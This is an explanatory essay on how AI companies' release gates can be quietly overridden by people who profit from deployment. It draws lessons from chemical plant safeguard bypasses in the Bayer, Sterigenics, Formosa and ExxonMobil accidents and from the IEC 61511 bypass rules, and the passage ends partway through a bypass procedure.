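# Release gates at AI companies: preventing quiet overrides by those who profit from release

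## Release gates and safety functions: the basic ideas

A release gate is a decision that an AI company requires before it deploys a model. To pass, the model must meet stated criteria, usually about what it can do and how well the company's safeguards work. Companies set out these criteria in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. The gatekeeper is the person or body with authority to stop the release.

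A company that uses a new model on its own code or research has deployed it internally, even if outsiders never get access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a gate can be placed before each.

People who gain from deploying a model can overrule those who judge whether it is safe to deploy. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, including staff with direct knowledge of the companies' unreleased models who feared executives would choose profits over safety. These staff were unnamed, and their fears don't prove that any executive has done so. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may hold back "even when it costs us".

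Chemical plants have a similar conflict. Production staff lose output whenever a safeguard shuts the process down, and they can often switch the safeguard off. The industry has written rules for when they may do so.

### From test results to deployment

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* is a detailed public account of how a company makes release decisions. OpenAI was rewriting it by August 2026 (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026), so details may change, but its stages are common. The template in *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, follows much the same order: evaluate the model, decide whether the risk is acceptable, proceed or not, and record the reasons.

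When a company has trained a new model, someone first has to decide whether the framework covers it. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, internal agents that substantially advance the capability frontier, and updates with unexpectedly large gains. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, decides doubtful cases. The coverage decision gives a team in a hurry its first chance to avoid the full process, because a model that passes for a minor update skips it. METR allows a lighter process for models "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, but the company must document its reasons for using it.

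A covered model then goes through automated tests. Each test has a threshold score, set in advance, which indicates that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the advisory group. The group then makes what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment", in which it may discount a result if the test's method looks weak. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 uses the same phrase.

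So a bad score does not by itself stop anything. There are decent reasons to leave room for judgement, since tests can be faulty and judgement can also make the outcome stricter. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI concluded after further evaluations that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that it needed stronger safeguards. But the same latitude lets a group under pressure explain away a bad score, and an outsider cannot tell sound judgement from an excuse without seeing the reasons.

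If the model has reached a threshold, the company prepares a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work and the risk that remains. The advisory group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard that is not defined numerically. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

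The recommendation goes to the chief executive, or someone they name, who makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. This is the most obvious place to set a result aside. The board can reverse the decision, but only if it learns of the decision in time.

Changes after launch can also undo the assumptions behind the earlier reports. Examples include giving customers access to fine-tuning (further training of the model), adding a powerful new feature or publishing the model's weights. OpenAI treats such changes as new deployments when the old reports no longer reasonably apply. But someone has to notice that a change qualifies, and a product team that loosens a filter because it annoys paying customers may not think of that as a release.

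### Open and quiet overrides

An override is a decision to deploy even though the gate's criteria are unmet or its gatekeeper has said no. The first condition matters when the chief executive is the gatekeeper and the safety panel only advises. A launch against the panel's advice could then look like an ordinary decision, because nobody can overrule the gatekeeper. But if the panel found the safeguards insufficient, the criteria were unmet and the launch was an override, even if everyone involved stayed within their powers.

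A quiet override is one that leaves no record, or whose record never reaches anyone able to reverse it. For example, an override recorded only in messages between the chief executive and the head of product is still quiet if the board never sees them.

Overrides are sometimes right. A test may have a bug, or a new version may fix a security hole in the model customers are already using, so that two more weeks of testing would leave them exposed for longer. An executive who overrides the gate openly may still be mistaken, but other people can examine the reasoning, object, and later compare it with what happened. A quiet override prevents this, and it also misleads whoever makes the next release decision, because they will think the earlier model passed.

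OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. The list of conditions is more useful to a reviewer than the justification, because the reviewer can check whether any of them have occurred. However, this documentation does not guarantee that a dissenting recommendation will reach the people who could act on it.

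### Who profits from release

Executives gain most visibly from a release. It brings in revenue and raises the value of the company, which they usually own part of, and their standing depends on keeping up with competitors. Investors gain in the same way, and they can press for speed without attending safety reviews. Employees at AI companies commonly receive part of their pay in shares, so they gain too, and this can include the people who run the safety tests.

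A stock market listing makes all of this more acute because it puts a daily price on the shares and makes them easier to sell. Anthropic has already gone public. The effect of OpenAI's planned listing is disputed. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company had distributed the team's work among other groups ahead of its share sale. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders in those areas all report to the head of safety.

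The same people would also suffer from a disaster, through lawsuits, regulation and a ruined reputation, and most of them presumably do not want to cause one. But revenue from a release is likely and arrives soon, while severe harm is unlikely in any single case, may come much later, and would fall largely on people outside the company. This difference can bias a close decision toward release even when everyone acts in good faith.

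METR deals with part of the problem by separating roles. Heads of research or product own the risks that their work creates, while a manager with no responsibility for that work monitors them and an audit function checks the process. However, the monitor and the auditor may hold the same shares as everyone else, so separating their duties does not separate their financial interests.

### How a plant safeguard works

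David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left in the autumn of 2026 and wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He wanted releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026). Process plants are a practical example of such layers.

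Suppose a pump fills a tank with flammable liquid, and an ordinary control system keeps the liquid at the level production requires. If that system fails, the tank can overflow. Engineers therefore add a separate level sensor near the top and wire it to a logic unit, which closes a valve on the feed pipe when the liquid reaches the sensor. Together, the sensor, logic unit and valve form a safety instrumented function, an automatic safeguard that brings a process to a safe state. Here, the safe state is a tank that has stopped filling. A well-chosen valve also closes when it loses power or signal, so a broken wire stops the feed too.

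A trip occurs when a safeguard acts to stop something, as when the feed valve closes. An interlock blocks an action until set conditions are met, such as by keeping the pump from starting while the tank's drain is open. According to guidance on control systems from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, an interlock resets itself once conditions are right, but a trip normally should not, so that a person has to restore the plant deliberately. A release gate has the form of an interlock, since it blocks deployment until the model meets the criteria.

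Safeguards fail, and engineers put a number on it. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a safeguard does not work when it is needed. Goteti (2020), in *Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511*, works through a pressure vessel whose protection follows the same pattern as the tank's. The vessel can withstand 5 bar and normally runs at 3. If the pressure passes 3.75 bar, a safety instrumented function shuts a valve; at 4 bar a mechanical relief valve opens. The ordinary control fails about once in ten years, and each of the two safeguards fails once in a hundred demands. If the failures are independent, and if a rupture always finds a spark, the yearly chance of an explosion is

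0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or once in 100,000 years, which is the target in the example.

Suppose someone disables the automatic shut-off. This is called a bypass, the deliberate and usually temporary disabling of a plant safeguard. One factor of 0.01 becomes 1, so while the bypass lasts, the rate rises a hundredfold to one explosion in 1,000 years. A one-day bypass raises the risk for the whole year by about 27 percent. If everyone forgets about the bypass and it stays on all year, the year's risk is a hundred times higher. Nothing looks different in the meantime, because the vessel runs normally with or without the safeguard.

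During a bypass, a plant uses a compensating measure, which is a temporary substitute for the lost protection. It might post an operator at a gauge with orders to close a valve by hand. People are less reliable than the machinery they replace. HSE assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten, or one time in a hundred with exceptional care over training and alarms. Goteti puts the failure rate under stress at between 50% and 100%. For an AI model, a compensating measure might be to give access only to a few vetted customers and closely monitor what they do.

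### Why plants need bypasses at all

A plant with no way to bypass its safeguards would be less safe. The safeguard on the tank may wait years for a real demand, and its sensor may jam unnoticed in the meantime. Staff therefore have to test it, and the probability of failure on demand depends heavily on how often they do. Many tests would shut the plant down unless technicians first disconnected part of the safety function. Repairs can also require a bypass, since a faulty sensor can trip a healthy process or may have to be removed for replacement. Some trips would also prevent start-up. For example, a safeguard that stops a pump when flow is too low would stop the pump every time it was switched on.

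These good reasons are also convenient excuses. Start-up is an especially dangerous time to be without protection, as a 2008 explosion at a Bayer pesticide plant in West Virginia showed. Engineers therefore settle in advance how a bypass will work. Goteti lists "How to bypass" among the questions for a safeguard's written specification, and IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in the process industries, has clauses on bypasses.

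### Where the comparison holds, and where it fails

The comparison between release gates and safety functions holds best for the organisation around the safeguard. HSE observes that companies install process control systems mainly for economic reasons, and it wants protective systems to be sufficiently independent of them, including in staffing and maintenance procedures. A similar argument supports keeping a release gate outside the control of the people who sell the product. Release gates, like protective systems, can also fail unnoticed. A gate that has approved every model so far may be working, or it may be unable to refuse one, and the record of approvals would be the same in either case.

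The comparison holds much less well for the act of stopping. The plant's feed valve closes automatically, whereas at a release gate a person has to say no, often to a superior and close to a launch date. The valve also closes if its signal fails, but under the *Preparedness Framework* OpenAI's leadership can decide without the advisory group, so the group cannot block a release by withholding its view.

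AI companies can build something closer to a trip when they have a clear signal to work with. Under OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The guidelines' pause applies to training, where software can watch for a defined event, and not to the decision to release.

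The safe state is also less certain for a model than for the tank, where it is a closed valve. The obvious equivalent for a model is to keep it inside the company, but Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", since staff and automated agents go on using it. Shutting everything off may be the wrong response in a plant too, because a reaction that gives off heat can need cooling long after the feed stops, but plant engineers usually know when this applies.

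Release criteria for AI models are also harder to apply than a physical measurement such as the level in a tank. Experts can look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon, or whether the safeguards against that are sufficient. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI took up the safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk that other dangerous industries use. It called this an aspiration and acknowledged that making a safety case as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

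An AI company also makes only a handful of major release decisions a year, each about a new kind of model, often under revised rules. Nobody can calculate a credible probability of failure on demand for a release gate from that record, so any figure a company quoted would be a guess. A single plant safeguard may face even fewer real demands, less than one a year, but engineers can pool failure records from thousands of similar valves and sensors in service elsewhere.

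The last difference is the rank of the person who wants the override. At a plant, that person is typically an operator or a shift supervisor, so a rule can require the signature of someone more senior who gains less from keeping the line running. The person who overrides a release gate is often the chief executive, who answers only to a board. Board members may own shares, and most of what they know comes from the chief executive's own staff.

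## How safeguards were bypassed in chemical accidents

On the night of 28 August 2008, a pressure vessel exploded at the Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two workers. The vessel had interlocks to prevent the conditions that led to the explosion, and a password was supposed to stop operators from switching them off. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency, investigates such accidents by interviewing staff and examining the plant's equipment and data. Its report, *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), describes in detail how the people running the plant bypassed its safeguards, mostly without thinking they were doing anything unusual.

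### The residue treater and its interlocks

The unit at Institute made methomyl, an insecticide. The process left a waste liquid, mostly solvent, that normally contained about 22 percent methomyl. Bayer burned this liquid as boiler fuel, but first had to reduce the methomyl to about 0.5 percent. It did so in the residue treater, a 4,500-gallon vessel in which hot solvent broke down the methomyl.

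Methomyl gives off heat as it decomposes, and it decomposes faster as it gets hotter. At about 135 °C it breaks down soon after it enters the vessel, so little of it builds up, and the large volume of solvent absorbs the heat. A cold vessel is dangerous because methomyl accumulates in it without reacting much, and a large quantity then reacts at once when the contents warm up.

For this reason the start-up steps had a fixed order. Operators had to fill the vessel to about 30 percent with clean solvent, circulate the solvent through a heater until it was hot enough, and only then let in the waste liquid. Three interlocks enforced this order by keeping the feed valve shut if the temperature was too low, the pressure was too high, or the solvent was not circulating. Bayer classed the temperature and pressure interlocks as safety interlocks, so bypassing them required a password, which the board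 operators who ran the unit from the control room did not have.

The vessel had little protection beyond these interlocks. Its original designers had concluded that no relief system could save it if the methomyl concentration went above the design limit.

### How bypassing became normal

The first design set a minimum vessel temperature of 85 °C, but methomyl did not break down well enough at that temperature. Engineers raised the minimum to 135 °C and added a heater to reach it. More than one operator told investigators that the heater could reach only about 130 °C, so the temperature interlock would keep the valve shut even when the vessel was nearly hot enough.

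Some operators dealt with this by bypassing the interlock. They opened the feed valve by hand when the solvent was still five to ten degrees below the required temperature, and the heat from the decomposing methomyl warmed it the rest of the way. This worked, and they got used to doing it.

The bypass worked because the vessel already held a large volume of hot solvent. But it removed the 135 °C limit entirely instead of lowering it to 125 °C, so the valve would now open even on a cold vessel. If engineers had studied the chemistry and found a slightly lower limit safe, they could have changed the setting. The interlock would then have stopped annoying the operators while still protecting the vessel from a cold start.

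The password did not prevent bypasses because supervisors at the site commonly left themselves logged in during start-ups so that operators could bypass safety systems they found troublesome. Anyone at the console could then switch off a safeguard, and a log that identified people by their accounts would have shown the supervisor as the person responsible.

The Chemical Safety Board concluded that managers were too far removed from the work to be aware that some operators bypassed critical interlocks. However, its 2009 *In House Testimony, CSB Chairman John Bresland Cites Significant Lapses* states that management personnel had long known the heater was undersized. These findings can both be true, but a manager who knew that the heater could not satisfy the interlock, and who saw the unit start up anyway, had good reason to ask how the operators were doing it.

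Bayer also missed two chances to find out. In 2005 a team carried out a hazard analysis, a structured review of what could go wrong in a process, spending an average of about two hours on each of 37 parts of the unit. Because the team assumed that operators followed the written procedure and that the interlocks were always on, it decided that the residue treater needed no further protection. It noticed that operators could make unauthorised changes to the control program and alarm settings, but it did not recommend restricting their access.

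The earlier chance came in 1993, when another company owned the plant and an explosion in the same unit killed a worker. A faulty flow indicator led to the explosion, but investigators also recommended revising the procedures for bypassing interlocks to deal with temporary bypasses during start-up. Fifteen years later, operators were still bypassing interlocks during start-up.

### The restart in August 2008

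Bayer had shut the unit down for an extended period to replace the residue treater and install a new control system. When staff began the restart in the last week of August, engineers had not verified all the new controls. The operators' written procedure was an unsigned draft that had been marked as under review since November 2007 and had no instructions for the new system. It was more than 1,000 pages long, and many operators did not rely on it because they felt they knew how to run the unit.

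The procedure required a trial run with solvent alone, but staff left the treater out of it. Including the treater would have filled and heated it before any methomyl went in, and should also have exposed a closed valve that kept steam from reaching the heater. Staff admitted to investigators that they had skipped this step but could not say who had decided to feed methomyl into the treater while it was empty and unheated.

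Meanwhile, faults elsewhere in the unit were raising the concentration of methomyl in the waste liquid far above normal. A missing valve and a broken one upset the balance of solvents, so the methomyl stayed dissolved instead of forming crystals. When operators opened a centrifuge and found no crystals, they concluded that the unit was not yet making methomyl. Four laboratory samples showed that it was, at up to eight times the permitted concentration for that point in the process, but nobody acted on the results. The waste liquid going to the treater was up to 40 percent methomyl.

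The dissolved methomyl also raised the liquid level in the centrifuges, which set off their high-level trip. The trip was responding to the same fault that was making the waste liquid so strong, but operators believed the alarms were related to a faulty relay in the new control system. They used the open supervisor login to bypass this trip too, and so lost a reason to look for that fault.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 August, a board operator opened the treater's feed valve by hand. The temperature interlock should have kept the valve shut, but the operators had bypassed it. The flow interlock should also have kept the valve shut, because nothing was circulating, but the programmers working on the new control system had left it bypassed.

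The night shift did not mention at the 6 a.m. handover that the treater was filling. The day shift thought it was empty and did not take the sample that was due. An operator started the circulation pump at 6:14 p.m., when the vessel was about 30 percent full and its contents were at 60 to 65 °C, about 70 degrees below the required temperature.

The temperature then began to rise. The board operator took this to mean the heater was working, but no steam was reaching the heater, and the heat was coming from the reaction. At about 10:25 p.m. a pressure alarm sounded. The operator suspected a blocked vent, a common fault on the old vessel, and sent two colleagues to look. They were close to the vessel when it burst at 10:33. One died at the scene and the other died 41 days later.

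The 5,700-pound vessel tore through the unit as it flew. A tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people at Bhopal, India, in 1984, stood about 70 feet away in the opposite direction. If the vessel had gone that way and struck the tank's protective frame near the top, the chemical might have escaped. The authorities told more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors.

The explosion had other causes besides the bypasses. Operators had bypassed the temperature interlock at earlier start-ups without an explosion, but this time the vessel was also nearly empty of solvent and the feed was almost twice its normal strength. Still, either interlock, if active, would have kept the feed valve closed, and the staff would have had to find out why.

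### Pressure without an order

Nobody at Bayer seems to have told the operators to hurry, and operations staff acknowledged that management had set no specific deadline. But they knew that Bayer needed methomyl to make another insecticide, Larvin, that demand for Larvin had risen, and that the stock of methomyl was running down. They were also using up fresh solvent faster than expected and needed the solvent recovery system, which included the treater, to replace it. *CSB issues final report on Bayer blast*, a summary in the trade magazine Safety+Health, describes a premature restart under pressure to resume production. That is consistent with the lack of a deadline, because the staff could see the stocks shrinking. An auditor who looked only for an instruction from management would have missed this pressure.

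Bayer had also abolished the first-line supervisors in its operating units, who might have blocked the methomyl restart. Between 2004 and 2007 it replaced them with self-directed teams of operators. The teams could ask a technical adviser for help, but the adviser for the restart had no experience of running that unit, worked days, and had left by the evening of the explosion. The Chemical Safety Board found that the team itself decided to start the unit, even though equipment and controls were not ready.

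The last formal check was the pre-startup safety review, which a plant carries out before restarting a changed process to confirm that the equipment, procedures and staff are ready. Bayer's reviewers worked through checklists with little direct involvement from operators or specialists. They answered "yes" when asked whether the operating procedures covered the changes, although nobody had revised the procedures for the new control system. They marked equipment checks as complete despite the missing valve. They answered "no" when asked whether the start-up had adequate technical support, and listed two people to follow it up but set no deadline, and the restart went ahead.

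That last answer is the most useful for anyone designing a release gate. The reviewers had found a real problem and recorded it honestly, but their "no" only created a task for someone instead of stopping the start-up.

### Permission from someone who misunderstood the danger

The Chemical Safety Board's *Sterigenics* (2006) describes an earlier accident, an explosion on 19 August 2004 at a plant in Ontario, California, that sterilised medical products with ethylene oxide, a toxic and highly flammable gas. Technicians there asked their supervisor for permission to bypass a safeguard, and he gave it, whereas the operators at Bayer used a supervisor's access without involving the supervisor.

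The plant put products in a sealed steel chamber and filled it with ethylene oxide gas to a concentration of about 40 percent. At the end of the cycle, pumps drew out some of the gas, and then a series of "gas washes" flushed out most of the rest with nitrogen or air. Only then was it safe to open the door, because opening it sent the remaining gas through a duct to a pollution control device with an open flame. Ethylene oxide can explode at any concentration above 2.6 percent.

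On the day of the accident, technicians had been testing a chamber after a fault. The last test, with no products inside, went well, and they were eager to return the chamber to use. They asked the maintenance supervisor whether they could skip the gas washes. He agreed and gave a technician the password, which the technician typed in. A few minutes later the technician opened the door while the gas inside was still at about 18 percent. The explosion injured four people in the control room. By chance, nobody was near the chambers, where three to seven people normally worked during a shift.

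The supervisor and technicians skipped the washes because they thought the washes were meant to remove gas that the products had absorbed, so an empty chamber would not need them. In fact, the first evacuation removed only 55 to 60 percent of the gas, whether or not the chamber held products. Other employees shared the mistake. Of the ten people investigators interviewed, only managers and senior engineers understood what the washes were for.

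The supervisor had the password because his maintenance work required it, and senior staff assumed he knew enough to use it well. A 1997 training session had covered the point, but he joined the company later and never received that training. The Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Final Report in 2004 Explosion at Sterigenics International Facility* criticises the company for giving him authority to bypass critical safety systems without making sure he understood the hazards. The chamber also had no instrument to measure the gas, so there was no reading to correct the misunderstanding before the door opened.

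A hazard analysis at this plant had gone wrong in much the same way as at Bayer. In 1993 the analysts considered what would happen if someone opened a door with gas inside. They recorded "no effect" because they expected the automatic controls to prevent it, and they did not consider that someone might override those controls.

### An emergency bypass that anyone could use

Bayer and Sterigenics protected their safeguards with passwords, but at the Formosa Plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, an operator could defeat an interlock by connecting an air hose. The Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) covers the explosion there on 23 April 2004, which killed five workers and seriously injured three.

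The plant made PVC in reactors filled with vinyl chloride, a highly flammable gas kept liquid under pressure. Operators washed out each empty reactor and drained the water through a valve at the bottom. An interlock kept this valve shut whenever the reactor's pressure was above 10 psi, since opening it on a working reactor would pour the contents into the building.

A previous owner, Borden Chemical, had added a bypass for emergencies. If the pressure in a reactor rose dangerously, operators might need to open its bottom valve to connect the reactor to an empty one, and the interlock would stop them. So Borden fitted quick-release connections that let an operator supply air directly to the valve through a hose. The procedure required a supervisor's permission, but this could be verbal, and the supervisor did not have to be present. No lock secured the hose, and its use left no trace.

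The operator died, so investigators reconstructed what happened next from the positions of the valves and hoses. He had been cleaning one reactor and probably went by mistake to the reactor in the same position in a neighbouring group. That reactor was running at an estimated 70 psi, so the interlock held its valve shut. He probably thought the valve was broken. He connected the emergency hose and opened the valve, releasing about 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride.

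The interlock had worked, but the operator could not easily tell a working interlock from a jammed valve. The displays showing the state of each reactor were upstairs, and operators on the lower level did not normally carry radios. Formosa had also cut the post of group leader, which had given each area an experienced worker who knew when a bypass was appropriate. A single shift supervisor now covered the whole plant.

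Formosa knew about the weakness. In 1992 a hazard analysis team had recommended a bypass that needed a supervisor's key, but the plant never installed one. About two months before the explosion, another operator used the hose without permission and sent the contents of a working reactor to the wrong tank, and vinyl chloride escaped through a vent. Formosa retrained its operators and gave itself until 1 April to redesign the bypass. Staff met several times but still had not agreed on a design when the reactor exploded three weeks after the deadline.

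Physical locks help, but people can share keys as easily as passwords. At Formosa's plant in Delaware City, each reactor's bottom valve had two locks, with one key for the cleaning operator and the other for the control room operator. In May 2005 the control room operator gave the second key to the cleaning operator, which the plant's policy allowed so that someone would always stay in the control room. The cleaning operator then went to the wrong reactor, undid both locks without anyone else checking which reactor it was, and released about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride.

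### An old permission used again

Even a written permission can let people bypass a safeguard if they reuse it after conditions have changed. This contributed to an explosion at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, on 18 February 2015.

Six days before the 2015 explosion at its Torrance refinery, ExxonMobil idled a unit that makes petrol because of trouble with equipment called an expander (BIC Magazine, *ExxonMobil Torrance blast stemmed from PSM issues, CSB says*). A valve separated the hydrocarbons from the air side of the unit. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB issues report on 2015 FCC unit blast at ExxonMobil refinery*, the valve failed, and hydrocarbons got through and ignited in an electrostatic precipitator, which removes dust from exhaust gas. The explosion injured at least two workers. The refinery ran at limited capacity for more than a year, which cost California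 drivers an estimated $2.4 billion, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Releases Final Report into 2015 Explosion at ExxonMobil Refinery* (2017).

ExxonMobil used a document called a variance to permit temporary departures from its normal operating procedures. For the work that preceded the explosion at its Torrance refinery, it relied on an outdated variance and did not first review whether the change was safe, according to AIHA's *CSB* (2016), which describes preliminary findings. The Chemical Safety Board's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) lists the reuse of a previous variance "without sufficient hazard analysis" among its key issues.

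An old permission was based on the condition of the equipment at the time, but it is still persuasive because someone once approved it and the job presumably went well. The Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary ExxonMobil (EM Torrance R1)* describes a remedy in which a team that includes an hourly operations worker and a safety representative meets to examine each proposed variance.

### Six routes around a safeguard

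The four accidents involved six different routes, and most plants would struggle to see them in their own records.

| Route | Example | What the records might show |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Bayer operators bypassed the temperature interlock at start-ups | Nothing, because nobody saw it as a decision |
| Shared access | Bayer supervisors left their logins open; anyone at Formosa could use the air hose | The wrong person's name, or no name |
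| Leftover bypass | Programmers left Bayer's flow interlock bypassed | Nothing, if the people now running the plant do not know about it |
| Reused permission | ExxonMobil relied on an old variance | A genuine approval, given for earlier conditions |
| Skipped review | Bayer staff skipped the treater's solvent run, and reviewers approved checks that were incomplete | A completed checklist |
| Uninformed approval | The Sterigenics supervisor agreed to skip the gas washes | Permission from someone with the power to give it |

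Safeguards can be bypassed in several ways in the same accident. Bayer's feed valve had two interlocks to protect the vessel against a cold, unmixed feed, but neither was active when the operator opened the valve. Operators had disabled one out of habit, and programmers had disabled the other through an oversight. Goteti's estimate for the pressure vessel assumed that failures were independent, but a hurried restart can disable several safeguards at once.

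An automatic logout after a few minutes would have made the bypasses at Bayer harder, and a locked hose might have prevented the explosion at Formosa. But stricter passwords and keys would not have helped at Sterigenics, where the supervisor was entitled to have the password, or at Torrance, where a company document gave the permission. In those cases, someone who understood the hazard needed to question the reasoning.

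Bypasses left in place after maintenance need a different remedy, because nobody is making a decision that a colleague could question. Formosa had a switch that disabled its gas detectors for maintenance, and the only sign that they were off was the position of the switch. The plant also kept wooden blocks beside its water-spray valves so that maintenance workers could stop the sprays from going off, but nothing ensured that they removed the blocks afterwards. In both cases, the next shift needed a way to see that a protection was disabled.

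### The bypasses that ended harmlessly

Accident reports show that these routes exist and how they work. Investigators arrive only after something has gone wrong, so we can't tell from their reports how often people use these routes or how dangerous a typical bypass is.

Suppose half of all chemical plant accidents involved a bypassed safeguard. Bypasses might be very dangerous, or plants might run with a safeguard bypassed half the time, in which case a bypass would make no difference to the risk. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how often plants run with a bypass and have no accident. The Bayer operators' earlier start-ups were such runs, and investigators learned of them only because a later start-up killed two people.

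The most relevant figures in these reports come from the Chemical Safety Board's comparison of ten of its own investigations. It found problems with operating procedures in six, and in all six, workers had departed from the procedures to get the job done. But the comparison again includes no plants that avoided an accident, and workers there may depart from procedures just as often. It also counts departures of every kind, so it doesn't show how often safeguards were bypassed, even at the plants that had accidents.

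The selection may also distort the ranking of routes. A bypass that slightly raises the risk for years may never appear in a report, even if it is far more common than the kind that quickly leads to an explosion and gets a long report. The table above is therefore a list of things to check for, and the number of examples in each row is no guide to which route an organisation should worry about most.

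Use of Formosa's air hose was undetectable, so managers could not know how many times operators had used it without permission before the two incidents in 2004. Bayer's control system did record departures from procedure, but the Chemical Safety Board found that managers had not reviewed the records effectively. An effective review might have revealed the habit of bypassing procedure at an earlier start-up, before it caused harm.

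## How chemical plants authorise, limit and record a bypass

The process industry's rules for keeping plants from losing track of bypasses, as Formosa and Bayer did, are in IEC 61511. This standard covers safety instrumented systems, the equipment that carries out safety instrumented functions. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the second edition, *Functional safety*, in 2016 and amended it in 2017.

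According to IEC's later commentary, *Functional safety* (2020), the standard's second edition drew on a decade of experience with the first and changed the rules on bypassing and compensating measures. Many countries recognise the standard as good engineering practice, and a growing number require it by regulation.

### What the standard requires

Under clause 16.2.4, a plant may keep running with a safety device in bypass only if a hazard analysis shows that compensating measures are in place and "provide adequate risk reduction". If the analysis finds no adequate substitute, the plant must stop the process or postpone the work. The standard's definition of a compensating measure, as quoted by Instrumentation Tools, a website for instrument engineers, covers only "planned and documented methods" of managing the risk, so an operator's promise to watch the gauge would not qualify.

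Clause 11.8.4 requires the plant to define the maximum time a system may spend in bypass, for repair or testing, while the process keeps running, but it does not specify a number of hours. Clause 16.2.7 states, "All bypasses need authorization and indication", and requires the plant to record the status of each one in a bypass log. Indication means that the people running the process can see that the safeguard is off.

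These clauses leave a lot to the company. Clause 16.2.7 does not specify who must authorise a bypass, so a production manager with an output target could do it, even though the standard requires an independent member for its formal safety assessments. Clause 11.7.2.3 requires protection against unauthorised use of bypass switches, for example by keys or passwords "in conjunction with effective management controls". Automatic time limits and a cap on the number of simultaneous bypasses appear only in a note, as measures a plant might consider.

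The standard is stricter about forcing, which means using engineering software to fix a signal at a chosen value whatever the instrument reads. If a technician forced a level sensor to read 50 percent, the safety logic would treat the tank as half full even while it overflowed. An ordinary bypass stops the sensor from triggering a shutdown but leaves its reading and alarms visible. Clause 11.8.6 prohibits forcing in application programs, operating procedures and maintenance. The one exception allows technicians to force a signal while the system stays in service if they have procedures and access security, and if an announcement or alarm tells others about it.

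Ed Marszal, who runs the safety consultancy Kenexis, reads this exception as covering maintenance only. According to the website Instrumentation Tools, plants usually bypass safeguards for start-up by forcing, which breaks the rule if Marszal is right. The website recommends building start-up bypasses into the safety logic instead, because that leaves a better record.

### One bypass from request to close-out

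The standard sets conditions for a bypass, and each plant has to turn them into a procedure. Marszal, who has contributed since 1994 to a committee that develops these standards, described one such procedure in a January 2026 episode of Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*. His company sells software for tracking bypasses, but most of the steps would also work on paper.

In the tank described earlier, a level sensor near the top makes a valve close before the tank overflows. Suppose the sensor has begun to give erratic readings, and a technician wants to replace it without stopping production.

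**Request.** The technician asks for a temporary change, stating exactly which sensor to bypass, why, and for how many hours. Elliott's paper for the equipment maker Schneider Electric, *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, lists bypassing the wrong device among the problems with traditional key switches. The technician should also have the new sensor in hand before starting. Clause 16.2.12 requires plants to have spare parts available so that nobody prolongs a bypass while waiting for a delivery.

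**Risk analysis.** Someone who understands the tank works out what could go wrong while the sensor is out of service. Marszal accepts either a checklist or a fuller hazard study for this. The risk depends partly on which component the technician disables. HSE's *Inspection of Loss of Containment (LOC)*, a guide for inspectors of offshore oil and gas installations, calls for special attention to bypasses of outputs, such as the valve. If only the sensor is out, an operator or another safeguard can still close the valve, but if the valve is out, every safeguard that relies on it is lost. The analyst also has to check which bypasses are already in place, because two that are each acceptable alone may together leave the tank with no protection.

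**Substitute protection.** The best substitute is a second instrument that does the same job and is still in service. If there isn't one, Marszal has a person do the sensor's job. The instructions must state which measurement to watch, at what reading to act and what to do. The person must also have enough time to act. For example, an operator who needs twelve minutes to notice the reading, walk outside and close a hand valve can't protect a tank that would overflow ten minutes after reaching the action level.

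Kenexis recommends that nobody activate a bypass until all approvals are complete. These may come from instrument engineering, operations and management. Each department can catch a different mistake. An instrument engineer may know that the sensor also feeds another safeguard, while the operations manager knows whether anyone is free to watch the gauge. HSE expects a higher level of authorisation for safety-critical instruments than for others.

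**Activation.** Kenexis describes a common design that combines a bypass command on the operator's screen with a separate, hard-wired "Bypass Enable" switch. In a Kenexis episode on operator interfaces, Marszal says he also sees more plants putting the controls on a dedicated computer in the shift supervisor's office. An operator then has to go to the supervisor and ask, and the supervisor knows who is using the computer. This fails if supervisors leave themselves logged in, as Bayer's did.

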